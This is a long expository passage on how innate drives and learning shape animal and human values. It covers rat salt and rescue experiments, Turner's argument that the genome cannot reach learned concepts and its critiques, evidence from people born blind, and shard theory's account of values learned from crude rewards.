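An innate need can also change how an animal responds to something it has learned about. Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested this in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, using laboratory rats that had never been short of salt. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. The rats found it disgusting and soon learned to turn away when the lever appeared. Some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever predicted sugar water, and the rats approached and nibbled that lever. A third lever predicted nothing.

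After at least 50 pairings of levers and tastes, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency. The next day, they presented the levers without salt or sugar. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. The drugs didn't make them more interested in the sugar lever or the lever that predicted nothing, so the rats had not simply become more active or more attracted to levers in general.

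The researchers did not let the rats taste the salt solution again until afterwards. The rats then licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do for sugar. These signs of liking were 40 times as frequent as on any previous day. But tasting the salt didn't make the lever any more attractive. Several days later, when the rats' sodium had returned to normal, the lever lost much of its appeal, although the rats had not tasted the 9% solution again.

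The simple rule for reward learning cannot produce this result. After 50 unpleasant experiences, the lever's V would be well below zero. When the lever first reappeared, nothing had yet happened to change that value, so the rats should have retreated.

Robinson and Berridge concluded that the brain works out how attractive a cue is at each encounter, from what the animal has learned and the present state of its body. A rough version would be:

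worth of the lever now = expected saltiness × worth of salt now

If the worth of salt changes from −1 to +1, the lever changes from repellent to attractive without further learning. Measurements in other rats provided some evidence of where the brain combines the lever's learned link to salt with the body's need for it. In part of the nucleus accumbens, a marker of neural activity rose by about 1,700% when salt-deficient rats saw the lever. Salt deficiency alone produced smaller increases in fewer areas.

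Dopamine's role is less clear. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons respond differently to the taste of salt depending on an animal's sodium level, but that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not reduce the appetite for salt. Animals also do not always revalue a cue as soon as their needs change. A LessWrong essay, *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, lists factors that may affect whether they do.

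The salt experiment rules out the idea that past rewards alone determine what a rat wants. These rats had never had a good experience with the lever or the solution. They also could not have used past experience to plan to approach the lever, because salt had never tasted good to them. Supporters of crude rewards can accommodate the result only by adding an innate circuit that evaluates an expected taste according to the body's needs.

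Trained detectors fit the result more naturally. Taste pathways lie in much the same place in every rat, so a learned predictor could signal "salt is coming" to an innate circuit that also monitors sodium, and that circuit would not have to recognise a lever.

The experiment shows how an innate need can act through a learned cue when what the animal needs has a fixed sensory signal. Salt has one because the tongue has receptors for it, but nothing comparable detects a sister's unhappiness. This limits what the experiment can tell us about people. Something else would first have to provide such a signal for the girl and her sister.

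### Which strangers rats will free

Rats also help other rats, and they have to learn which ones to help. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, put a free rat in an arena with another rat trapped in a clear tube, whose door only the free rat could open. If it had not done so after 40 minutes, an experimenter opened the door halfway, and both rats stayed in the arena for the rest of the one-hour session. The researchers repeated this for 12 days and counted how many free rats learned to open the door.

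All the free rats were male Sprague-Dawleys, a white strain. The trapped rat was either a Sprague-Dawley or a Long-Evans, a strain with black and white fur.

| Free rat's experience | Trapped rat | Rats that learned to open the door |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with white rats | White cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Lived with white rats | White stranger | 10 of 12 |
| Lived with white rats | Black-and-white stranger | 4 of 16 |
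| Lived with a black-and-white rat | That cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Had lived with one black-and-white rat for two weeks | Black-and-white stranger | 8 of 12 |
| Grew up among black-and-white rats from birth | Black-and-white stranger | 5 of 8 |
| Grew up among black-and-white rats from birth | White stranger | 1 of 8 |

Overall, 34 of 47 rats (72%) freed a rat of a familiar strain, but 5 of 24 (21%) freed one of an unfamiliar strain. Knowing the individual made no clear difference. After two weeks with one black-and-white rat, most rats helped strangers that resembled it.

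The most informative evidence comes from the white rats raised with the other strain. If rats had an innate preference for helping their own strain, these rats should have freed white strangers. Only one did, and it was the only one in its group that had been with other white rats after its eyes opened. However, the groups were small, and the fostered rats were more anxious than the others, possibly because of the fostering. The fostered rats that helped began on about the eighth day on average, compared with the fourth or fifth day for the rest.

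It may also be wrong to call this behavior helping. The two rats stayed together after the door opened, so the free rat might have wanted company rather than the other's relief. Distress alone was clearly not enough to make most rats open the door. Most left an unfamiliar kind of rat in the tube, even though the researchers found no difference in alarm calls between the familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

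The experiment is strong evidence against an innate template of the rat's own strain, but it does less to distinguish among the three candidate answers. If pleasant contact with a cagemate trains a detector, the detector would respond to whatever smells, sounds or markings the cagemate had, and so to strangers that share them. If crude rewards such as warmth and play make rats value their companions, they could also come to value strangers that share those features. A concept-scanning circuit might search for a learned idea of "my kind of rat", but the results can be explained without one.

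The perforated divider that Liu and colleagues used could help test the role of touch. A white rat could live for two weeks beside a black-and-white rat that it could see, hear and smell but not touch. If touch trains the detector, the white rat should not later help black-and-white strangers, even if they look familiar.

### How innate circuits might direct learning

The rats' willingness to help depended on which rats they had lived with, and rats normally live with their relatives. Innate circuits may help bring about such experiences. *Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain* proposes that the hypothalamus, together with innate preferences in sensory circuits, makes a young animal do things its forebrain can learn from. The forebrain gradually takes over much of the control of behaviour.

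Suckling is an example of an innate drive that also leads to social learning. A newborn mammal's hypothalamus and sense of smell lead it to its mother's nipple for milk. While it feeds, it learns the smells of its mother and siblings, which it later uses to recognise them.

The hypothalamus can influence the forebrain in three main ways. It connects to areas near the amygdala and hippocampus that affect motivation. It also sends signals through the thalamus, much as the senses do, and releases chemical messengers such as oxytocin directly into the forebrain. These connections make the proposal anatomically plausible, but they do not show how much of an animal's learning they control.

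The innate preference for faces may come from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals directly from the eyes. Its upper layers contain a map of the visual field, and its deeper layers can turn the eyes and head towards a point on the map or start a defensive movement. A dark shape that expands overhead, as a diving hawk would, makes a mouse freeze or run for shelter even if the mouse has never met a predator. The circuit only needs to detect that something above the animal is dark and growing quickly.

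A similarly crude circuit could turn a baby's eyes towards anything that resembles a face, as Conspec is supposed to do. *Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain* cites recordings from macaques in which some neurons in the superior colliculus responded selectively and very quickly to face-like patterns. The speed suggests that the signal did not have to pass through the cortex first. But the macaques were adults that had seen many faces, so the preference might have come from experience.

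The cortex has its own areas for faces. Genes seem to determine where they are, but they work normally only if the animal sees faces while it is young. This partly supports both sides. The face areas have to learn, as Byrnes would expect. But if they are in roughly the same place in every individual, development could in principle connect them to an emotional circuit, so a concept-scanning circuit would be easier to build for "face" than for "betrayal". That connection would still not pick out a particular person, such as a sister.

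Development can connect neurons more precisely in the hypothalamus, because different neurons there make different proteins. Liu and colleagues compared their neurons with an atlas that sorts cells in the preoptic region by which genes are active in them. The isolation neurons matched one excitatory type, and most of the reunion neurons matched one inhibitory type. A genome could use such molecular differences to specify that one type should connect to another. It could not specify connections to the girl's concept of her sister this way, because no gene is active only in the neurons that happen to store it.

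The match between cell types and drives is only approximate. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, galanin neurons made up 33% to 44% of the preoptic cells active during parenting, depending on the group of mice. Only 17% to 27% of the galanin neurons were active. Some of the inactive ones may serve other purposes, such as mating.

### How much applies to people

Most of these experiments used mice or rats, but some evidence comes from other mammals. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* reports that damage to the medial preoptic area disrupts parental care in sheep and marmosets as well as rodents. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus can provoke attacks in cats and monkeys, according to *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression*. It would be surprising if people had lost these circuits altogether.

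The cues that trigger these circuits have probably changed more. Many social triggers in mice are smells or pheromones, and a substance in female mice's tears makes males less likely to attack. Primates rely much more on sight to recognise one another and interpret expressions. A human circuit for parental care might therefore respond to a baby's face or cry where a mouse's responds to a pup's smell, but the mouse experiments cannot show which cues people use.

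Most of the experiments also used adult animals. If light makes an adult mouse groom a pup, the circuit can produce grooming, but experience may have helped shape it. Evidence that a drive is unlearned is stronger when the animal has never been in the relevant state before, as with the rats' first salt deficiency.

Researchers cannot kill or modify neurons in healthy people to test these ideas, and brain scans are a poor substitute. The region that controls attack in mice is about 0.7 millimetres long. The human hypothalamus is larger but still small, and it lies deep in the head. Ordinary brain scans measure changes in blood flow across blocks of tissue a few millimetres wide, each containing many neurons. If people have isolation neurons and reunion neurons side by side, as mice do, a scan would combine their signals.

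## The 2022 argument that the genome cannot find learned concepts

No gene marks the neurons that hold a child's idea of her sister, so the genome cannot connect them the way it connects cell types in the hypothalamus. In July 2022 Turner made a general argument from this difficulty in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum used by many AI safety researchers.

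The essay starts from a problem in AI. Suppose engineers want to make an AI system value trees by rewarding it according to how many trees it believes there are. An untrained network has no concept of a tree, and nobody can predict which part of the network will come to hold one, or in what form. The engineers therefore can't write a program before training that will be able to read this number from the trained network. Turner thought evolution had faced the same obstacle with the human brain.

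### From random connections to simple machinery

Turner's reasoning has five steps:

1. Concepts such as death and family belong to the brain's world model, which is probably in the cortex.
2. The cortex probably starts with random connections, so these concepts form during life and at no predictable place, or "neural address".
3. To connect an innate circuit to a concept, the genome would have to specify the connection before the concept exists.
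4. The genome therefore probably cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes the person afraid.
5. The same applies to many other values and biases, so they must come from simpler innate machinery.

The simpler machinery would include the brain's large-scale layout, its systems for learning from reward and by prediction, and settings such as how fast each region learns. In support of the second step, Turner noted that even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person. The variation is limited, since most people rely mainly on the left hemisphere for language.

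Turner defined direct specification narrowly. The genome directly specifies a detector for thoughts of death if it specifies a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about death. The genome indirectly helps to specify the whole adult brain, including all its concepts, much as engineers indirectly specify a trained network by choosing the training method and the data. In the discussion below the essay, Turner gave the example of the cells in visual cortex that respond to edges. In Turner's view, nearly everyone's brain learns to detect edges because this is useful for seeing, so the genome does not directly specify the detectors.

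Turner's essay lists many things that no innate circuit could detect. Some are thoughts, such as those about one's family, one's goals, seeking power, or cheating on a partner. Others are judgements, such as that somebody is running a scam or has higher status, or that a story is fictional. The list also includes the triggers of well-known biases, such as a sunk cost, an expense that a person can't recover but that still influences their decisions.

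People can keep their values when their basic picture of the world changes. For example, a child who loves dogs still loves them after learning that they are made of cells. Turner doubted that the genome contains a procedure for transferring the love to the new picture. The love may persist because people never replace one picture with another. They may instead have many overlapping ways of thinking about a dog, and rarely think of it as a heap of cells because that is rarely useful.

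The biases may not belong on the list, since a brain could fall for sunk costs without any circuit that detects them, perhaps by taking shortcuts to save limited computing power. Turner answered that limited computing power could explain almost any bias, so it explains little about why people have these particular ones. That objection is fair, but it gives no reason to expect a detector. The argument matters more for values, because caring about a sister does require something in the brain to respond to her.

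Turner made an exception for sensory cues. Nerve cells that carry signals from the retina lie in predictable places, so the genome could connect them to a detector for cute faces, and the detector could trigger reward. Turner's argument is therefore compatible with all the sensory proxies, including the dummies that fooled Lorenz's birds and the cloth tunnel that satisfied lonely mice.

### A three-way choice about AI

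Turner concluded that at least one of three statements must be true:

1. AI developers can overcome the obstacle, and the genome has already overcome it.
2. The genome has overcome it, but in a way that AI developers cannot copy.
3. The genome cannot directly reach the vast majority of interesting human concepts and mental events.

The three statements cover nearly every possibility, because either the genome reaches most such concepts or it does not, and if it does, developers either can copy the method or cannot. Turner favoured the third statement, that the genome does not reach most of them. He thought that either the first or the third would be enormous news for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If the first is true, developers can look for the genome's method and copy it. If the third is true, people come to care about dogs and friends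 even though no innate circuit identifies those concepts, so developers might also be able to align an AI system without reading its concepts.

Turner at first gave a less than 4% chance that evolution had produced a circuit that detects thoughts about other people. After talking with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, Turner gave about an 8% chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events. The two numbers are hard to compare because the claims differ somewhat. On 29 August 2022, Turner lowered the estimate to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's criticism of Lorenz.

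Lehrman's criticism is a weak reason for the change. Kuo traced pecking in chicks to movements inside the egg, but chicks still reliably develop a circuit for it. Explaining how a circuit develops does not make it less likely that development can produce one.

### Matching a cue to a concept

The third step of the argument is the easiest to attack. The genome might specify a way for the brain to find the right connection later, rather than specifying the connection in advance. The most discussed proposal is proxy matching, and imprinting is its model case.

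An innate circuit in a newly hatched chick responds to a crude cue, such as a large moving object that stays nearby, while the chick's forebrain learns to represent the things around it. Suppose the innate circuit fires 100 times on the first day. The learned pattern for the hen is active during 90 of those firings and seldom at other times, while the pattern for a bush swaying in the wind is active during 8. If the brain strengthens connections between cells that are active together, the hen's pattern will come to make the chick follow her. The genome therefore doesn't need to describe a hen, as long as the cue separates her from the alternatives during a short critical period. After that, the learned pattern takes over.

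The proposal predicts that a young bird can mistake a person or a glider for its mother in the first hours, but that later only a close imitation should work. The experiments with chicks fit the first half of the proposal better than the second, because the learned preference did not replace the innate preference for the jungle fowl.

Supporters of proxy matching also apply it to human emotions. Cues such as body shape might first attach attraction to a particular person, and smiles, glances and touches between that person and somebody else might then trigger jealousy. People also get angry at objects that don't work, which is the sort of mistake a crude cue would cause. The suggested cue for kinship is how much of the cortex models a person, because people usually know their relatives best.

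The suggestion about kinship does not fit the sibling study by Lieberman and colleagues, in which years of living together made little difference to altruism when the maternal cue was present.

Turner did not think imprinting was a counterexample, because a chick can see its mother, and the signals from its eyes arrive at predictable places. Abstract cases are harder, since a letter that breaks a promise looks much like one that keeps it. Turner asked what cue could make people care so reliably about punishing cheats, and considered an innate detector for the bodily signs of anger but found it implausible. A supporter of proxy matching replied that it needs to be only reasonably reliable, and only when an animal's early surroundings are normal. This answers a worry about unusual upbringings but does not identify a cue for cheating.

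Part of this disagreement is about the word "direct". Once the matching is complete, a circuit with an innate output fires when the chick recognises its mother and not otherwise. That nearly satisfies Turner's definition, although the genome supplied a teaching signal rather than the learned concept's location in the brain.

The cue could also work in two ways. It might connect the learned concept to an innate reaction, as a trained detector would. Or it might only produce reward, in which case the brain forms the concept because the concept helps it get more reward, as in shard theory. A brain could do both. A cue may also influence which concepts form, as a newborn's attention to faces presumably does.

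### Specifying a concept by examples

A second proposal is that the genome could describe a concept loosely with a few examples, without defining its boundaries. As a thought experiment, suppose the genome contained ten compressed pictures of trees. Once the brain had matured, some innate process could run the pictures through it, find the neuron that responded most strongly to all ten, and connect that neuron to an emotional circuit.

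The genome might specify death in a similar way, as the thing that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves its victims unable to do anything. Suppose each learned concept in a child's brain responds to these three clues with a strength between 0 and 1.

| Learned concept | Follows serious illness | Resembles dreamless sleep | Leaves people unable to act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
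| Sleep | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Recovery | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Moving away | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Death | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

No single clue is enough to identify death, since sleep fits the second one as well as death does, but death has by far the highest total score across the clues. The method would also work despite cultural differences, because people who believe in ghosts and people who don't still agree that the dead have much less influence over the world, which is what mattered to our ancestors.

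Turner objected that the clues have the same problem as the concept. A child also has to learn "serious illness" and "unable to act", and these concepts form at no predictable place in the brain. Each clue would need clues of its own, until the chain reached something an innate circuit can detect, such as pain, stillness or a smell.

Children's behaviour also counts against an innate fear of death that is triggered once the concept forms. If an innate circuit detected the concept, children should become afraid as soon as they understood it. But adults often have to tell them that death is bad, and that a dead person is not just asleep or far away. The fear could instead follow from other things a person cares about. For example, evolution cannot have prepared people to hate having an arm turned into a balloon animal, but most would hate it, because they can work out what it would be like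 and see that it conflicts with much that they want.

The proposal's author conceded that fear of death might arise in this way, and expected only a few things to be innate, with the rest emerging from how those few interact. Of the three statements, the author preferred the second, arguing that a method good enough for human brains might fail in a much more capable AI system with stranger concepts. Turner asked whether this was really the third statement with a few exceptions. The two positions seem to differ only in how many exceptions each allows.

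Specification by examples is also difficult in practice, because a brain would need to replay the stored examples, compare the responses of billions of neurons, and grow a connection to the neuron that best matched the examples. It could avoid these steps if ordinary life supplied the examples. An innate circuit that detects a cue could mark the right moments as they happen, and connections from active neurons could strengthen at those moments. However, this would turn specification by examples into proxy matching.

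### Signals from the body

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought Turner should have started with the control systems that are older than the cortex. Animals regulated their energy, temperature and reproduction long before any of them had a cortex, and even organisms without neurons find food and avoid danger. Evolution could therefore connect the cortex to these older systems, and did not need to connect it to raw signals from the eyes and ears.

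On this view, the connection runs through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. Kulveit relies on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its inputs and tries to reduce its errors, either by changing the prediction or by acting. A few predictions cannot change. In a comment included in *All of Jan Kulveit's Comments + Replies*, Kulveit describes them as false predictions that evolution inserts, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston calls fixed priors. One might be "I am not hungry". When the body signals hunger, the brain cannot give up this prediction, so it can remove the error only by eating. The brain then builds detailed knowledge of food, shops and recipes around this fixed prediction.

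Fear would work similarly. A person sees a lion, older circuits release stress hormones, and the cortex senses the heart racing. Because the cortex is always learning to predict the body, its concept of a lion comes to include the fear. A later review of *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* made the same case more bluntly, calling the essay influential but confused. It argued that the cortex learns many of its concepts partly to predict bodily signals, so those concepts are tied to the older circuits from the start. According to the review, anyone can check this by thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon.

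Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed the older control systems, and that the genome may well have more access than Turner had supposed. But Turner knew of no evidence that the genome has meaningful access to abstract concepts, and asked whether the reviewer did. In an earlier exchange, Turner had accepted that evolution did not have to build motivation from nothing, but could not see how bodily signals would make love for one's family any easier to explain.

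Turner's question about the family is a good one. The rats that approached the salt lever were responding to a change in their own bodies. But when a girl's sister is unhappy in another room, nothing in the girl's body changes unless her brain already connects her sister's unhappiness with a reaction of her own. Something has to create that connection. Bodily signals are good for training the brain, but in social matters they need a cue to trigger them, and a cry that innate circuits can detect would be an obvious candidate. The signals could then help the reaction spread from the cry to the thought of the sister.

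The weapon example is weaker evidence than the reviewer thought. It shows that a thought can set off an innate reaction in an adult, but a concept-scanning circuit, a trained detector or a history of reward could each explain that. Prediction alone also doesn't explain how a thought causes fear. Even if the cortex perfectly predicted a racing heart, it would also have to send signals down to the circuits that control the heart for the thought alone to cause fear. Such pathways exist, including through the amygdala, and the dispute is about how the right thoughts come to activate them.

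### A coarse model from birth

Another suggestion is that the brain starts with a rough model of the world that already includes a few concepts, such as other people. Learning divides these concepts into finer ones but never replaces them. The rough model might distinguish only "a person is nearby and calm" from "a person is nearby and distressed". The girl later learns to tell her sister from her friends, and teething from a grazed knee. A reward or punishment attached to "a person is nearby and distressed" would automatically apply to every finer state within it, including "my sister has grazed her knee".

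In this scheme, rewards can depend on the rough concepts but never on those that learning adds. The genome would not have to find a learned concept, because every learned concept would already belong to an innate one. The idea resembles the minimal sufficient specification that Tooby and colleagues had proposed. It comes from a formal theory of agents whose goals concern the world and not just their own sensations, and the case for it relies more on mathematics than on evidence about brains. The argument is that a simple theory of this kind is likely to describe people too.

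A brain might equally learn to behave as such a theory describes without the genome specifying any of it. The scheme also assumes that every new idea stays inside the right rough category. That is true by definition in mathematics, but a brain would need a mechanism to keep the girl's growing knowledge of her sister attached to an innate "person" state, which is the original problem again. If the cortex learns from scratch, the rough model would also have to be outside it, perhaps in the brainstem, where circuits can detect a face-like pattern or a cry but probably not a person as such.

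### What "specify" could mean

The same critic objected that "directly specified" has no clear meaning, because with a suitable code, anything can specify anything else. A more exact approach treats a brain as the product of a genome and an environment:

trait = h(f(genome, environment))

Here, f stands for development, which produces a brain, and h picks out one property of that brain, such as how much the person cares about dogs. Researchers could then measure the mutual information between the genome and the trait, and between the environment and the trait. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Alternatively, they could ask whether the trait is easier to change by altering the genome or the environment. The critic guessed that most of what people value comes from the genes, because people are broadly similar.

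Mutual information is precise, but it measures something other than what Turner asked about. Suppose half of a population grows up with dogs and comes to love them, while the other half does neither. A person's upbringing then provides 1 bit of information about whether they love dogs, and their genome provides none. Yet everyone might have an innate circuit that turns early contact with a dog into love, and without it, nobody would love dogs. Because everyone has the circuit, it doesn't account for any of the differences between them.

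Another critic proposed a practical test, which was to look for a gene whose only noticeable effect is to change how people think about seeking power. Finding one would show that the genome has fine control over that concept, however indirect the mechanism. But it would be hard to show that the gene affected nothing else. Turner and Pope already accepted that genes can make people more or less interested in power. They wanted to know how genes do this, because AI developers could copy only the mechanism.

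### The argument from people born blind

The argument depends most on the claim that learned concepts have no predictable location in the brain. Turner considered an obvious way their locations might be predictable. Cells that detect edges form at the back of the brain, where signals from the eyes arrive. Cells that detect shapes might always form a certain distance further along, and the concept of a person further still. The locations of the simple concepts and the distances between concepts would then be enough to locate all the others.

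Turner replied with the case of people born blind. Their cortex develops very different functional areas, so the concept of a person should form in a different place than it does in sighted people. An innate circuit wired to the usual place would not connect to it, and people born blind would lack whatever that circuit contributes to caring about others. But they care about other people as much as anyone does. Turner concluded that the circuit either doesn't exist or isn't an important cause of caring.

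The first part of this is well supported. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues found that the visual cortex became active when people who had lost their sight early in life read Braille. The next year, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues found that such readers made more mistakes identifying Braille letters when magnetic pulses disrupted their visual cortex. Later studies found that in people born blind, parts of the visual cortex respond to spoken sentences. Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023, however, that such reorganisation mostly strengthens abilities an area already had, and does not give it new ones.

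But the visual cortex can take on a new use without the concept of a person moving elsewhere in the brain. In 2009 Marina Bedny, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Rebecca Saxe scanned people blind from birth while they listened to stories about what the characters believed. The stories activated the same regions as in sighted people, including one where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, so these regions evidently form in the usual place without sight. They contribute to thinking about other minds, but they are not a detector for people.

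Even the region for faces seems to be in the same place in people born blind. In sighted people, part of the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, responds more strongly to faces than to other things. In 2020 N. Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues scanned people born blind while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects, such as chairs. The same part of the fusiform gyrus responded more strongly to the faces. The researchers suggested that the region forms there because of its long-range connections to other parts of the brain.

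Other experiments support the same conclusion. In 2017 Job van den Hurk and colleagues reported that sounds connected with faces, bodies, objects and scenes produce patterns of activity in this part of the brain that are similar in blind and sighted people. In 2023 Paula Plaza, Josef Rauschecker and colleagues trained people who had been blind since early life to recognise simple faces that a device had turned into sound, and these sounds activated the left face region. Experience may still be necessary, as it is for the face areas of monkeys. Blind people have touched their own faces and probably other people's, so these experiments don't rule this out.

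So the evidence from people born blind does not refute the idea of a predictable address, although Turner thought it did. For regions about a centimetre across, the evidence now favours the idea. It also exposes a gap between the argument's second and third steps. An innate connection is still possible when the cortex learns from scratch, provided that an area reliably learns about the same subject, although Turner thought learning from scratch was enough to rule it out.

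Turner's own estimate moved in this direction in October 2024, rising from 3% to 30% because of a new technique for training artificial networks called gradient routing. Engineers using it choose which parts of the network each kind of training example can change. If examples on one subject can change only one small section, what the network learns about that subject tends to collect there. The engineers still can't say how the section will represent the subject, but they know roughly where that representation will be. Turner did not know whether the genome directs learning to particular areas of the cortex in this way, but thought it possible.

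However, no one has shown that an innate circuit uses any of these addresses. A region for faces could be in the same place in everybody without having an innate connection to reward. A face region would also be a strange basis for caring about others in people born blind, who get to know them mostly by voice and touch. Children who lose the usual region through early injury or surgery would provide a better test than blind people. If the corresponding region in the other hemisphere took over and the children's emotional reactions to faces remained normal, a fixed connection from the original region could not be essential to those reactions.

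### The version that survives

The title of Turner's essay is too strong. Innate circuits can respond to learned concepts if a sensory cue or a bodily signal trains the connection, and imprinting is a clear example in animals. They might also respond to a few broad categories, such as faces, whose representations form in much the same part of every cortex.

A narrower claim holds up well, namely that the genome cannot contain a ready-made connection to a concept whose position and form depend on one person's experience. Brain scans show a region for faces, but no one could have predicted before the girl's birth which of its cells would come to respond to her sister. The same is true of ideas such as betrayal, which have no characteristic look or sound and, as far as anyone knows, no region of their own. Even if the objections are right, the genome either still cannot connect to such concepts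 or connects to them through something that an innate circuit can already detect.

That makes concept-scanning circuits unlikely for most of what people care about. But the narrower claim is compatible with both a brain that has many innate social cues and a brain that has only a few crude rewards.

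## Shard theory: values learned from crude rewards

Even if no innate circuit can find the girl's concept of her sister, a few simple rewards and a lot of learning might be enough to make her care about her. Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, argued for this in September 2022. They called each learned influence on a person's decisions a shard. A shard becomes active in situations like those in which it once led to reward, so most of a person's many shards are inactive at any moment.

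### Three assumptions about the brain

The theory makes three assumptions:

1. The cortex starts with connections that are random in their details, although the genome sets its large-scale layout.
2. The brain learns by predicting what its senses will report next, and this builds the world model.
3. The brain also learns from reward, which innate circuits trigger in response to simple events such as sugar on the tongue.

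Pope qualified these assumptions in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. The genome specifies some brain areas more than others, and Pope thinks it gives the prefrontal cortex hardly any ready-made behaviour. Pope accepts that a few reactions are innate, such as flinching from pain, and thinks infants are probably biased towards looking at faces. Things that predict a reward, such as the sound a trainer always makes before giving a dog a treat, can become rewarding too.

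The first assumption is the least secure, given the evidence that genes divide up the cortex before birth. But the theory could survive without it, because a cortex with some innate content would still learn its values from reward, as long as that content did not include the values.

### From juice to friendship

Turner and Pope's main example is a baby who comes to want juice. At first the baby moves more or less at random, and one movement happens to bring juice to its mouth. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens some of what the brain was doing just before. AI researchers call the problem of choosing what to strengthen "credit assignment". David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) suggests a rule simple enough for a primitive circuit: strengthen whatever was active in the last 30 seconds, except what was already active just before that.

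This rule makes many mistakes. It credits reaching for the juice, but also a kick that happened at the same time. Over many drinks, however, reaching gains far more credit because it regularly comes before the reward, while kicking does so only by chance. Behaviours can also form chains. If crying happens to make an adult bring the juice within reach, crying gets some of the credit.

Meanwhile, the baby has been learning to predict what it will see and feel, and its world model now includes the idea of juice as something that still exists when out of sight. This idea is active whenever the baby drinks, so it gets credit too. The thought of juice can then activate the shard when no juice is in view. The baby turns round for a pouch it saw a minute ago, and a year or two later it asks for the juice in the fridge. Once the child can plan, the shard makes it more likely to choose plans that its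 world model predicts will end in juice. Turner and Pope call this bidding for plans.

Shard theory answers the symbol grounding problem by proposing that the innate circuit detects only sugar, and that the concept of juice becomes connected to wanting because it was active when the circuit fired.

Friendship begins with a friend's smile instead of a taste. A small calculation shows how the friend could gain influence over a child's decisions. Suppose a girl playing alone sees another child nearby. She can walk over or carry on playing. Each feature of the situation has a strength, which starts at zero, and s is the total for the features present:

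chance of walking over = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If she walks over and the other child smiles, each feature present gains 1 minus that chance. This rule is standard in machine learning, and Turner and Pope did not propose it as an exact description of the brain. Suppose she meets the same friend in four places, walks over each time, and always gets a smile.

| Place | Chance of walking over | Strength of "friend" afterwards | Strength of the place afterwards |
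|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shop | 62% | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Park | 71% | 1.17 | 0.29 |
| Beach | 76% | 1.41 | 0.24 |

In a fifth place, she would walk over to her friend 80% of the time, and to an unfamiliar child still 50% of the time. The friend has gained the most influence because the friend was present for every smile. The garden has gained a little, so she would approach an unfamiliar child there 62% of the time.

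Turner expects people to care more about friends they can see, because most of the rewards came when the friends were in view. The prediction seems true, but an innate circuit that responds to faces and voices would have the same effect.

The calculation produces a habit of approaching a friend, but not concern for the friend's welfare. Comforting a friend often leads to a smile too, so plans that make the friend happy could gain strength in the same way. It is harder to explain why people keep caring when the smiles stop, as they do when a friend is depressed or has died. Perhaps the thought of the friend has become rewarding by then. But a sound that a trainer has paired with treats also stops being rewarding if the treats no longer come, so this answer is incomplete.

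### Why people mostly do not seek reward itself

Reward affects the strengths in this calculation, but it plays no part in the choice itself. The girl could follow the rule without a concept of reward. Turner concluded that reward shapes what a learner wants but does not usually become what the learner wants.

Turner's example is eating pizza with friends after work. Before the first bite, a person has been thinking about the friends, the nearby shop and where their wallet is, and the reward reinforces those thoughts. If they had been thinking "this is going to feel great", the reward would reinforce that thought instead, and they would gradually become more interested in pleasure. Turner thinks most people have some interest in pleasure, but that it is weaker than their other values.

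If shard theory is right, the same reward can produce different values depending on what a person is thinking at the time. A writer who hears praise from a friend should become keener to please if she is thinking about the friend's approval, but keener to be right if she is thinking about having got a difficult argument right. Psychologists could test this by giving people identical praise while directing their thoughts to different things.

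Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up maximising its reward, but they assume it tries every action, usually many times. A person who learned that way would have to try every addictive drug. People leave most things untried, partly because they can foresee what would happen. In Udell's account, people avoid heroin because they expect it to create a powerful new desire that would crowd out everything else they care about. Udell thinks someone might similarly turn down a place at a prestigious law school because they fear the career would make them more selfish.

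Turner also mentions that most people would probably choose the pleasure of eating pizza over the pizza itself, unless they were very hungry. This counts against the theory, because it suggests that the experience is most of what people want from food. The theory could plausibly reply that people think about the taste while they eat but about the friend while they visit a friend, though nobody seems to have checked this.

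### Addiction

Addiction is a test of shard theory because an addictive drug provides a strong reward without any of the things that normally come with one. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever again and again for an electrical pulse to certain parts of the brain. In later experiments, some hungry rats kept pressing instead of eating. Shard theory easily explains this. The rats pressed the lever just before the reward, so the reward reinforced pressing, and they couldn't foresee how pressing would affect their other interests.

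Most people's avoidance of heroin is weaker evidence for shard theory than Udell suggests. Heroin can lead to illness, poverty and prison, so someone who cared only about lifetime reward might refuse it too. A clearer test would be a hypothetical drug that was legal, free and harmless to health but made its users care mainly about the drug. If shard theory is right, most people should still refuse it, whereas someone who cared only about lifetime reward should take it.

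The theory is better at explaining why people act inconsistently. Udell describes drinkers who carefully avoid bars but binge once alcohol is in front of them. Filan mentioned dieters who don't want Oreos near them. Pope replied that a person with one fixed set of preferences would gain nothing by hiding the Oreos, since they could weigh the pleasure against the diet and decide. Hiding them makes sense if the desire for Oreos becomes strong only when they are in view.

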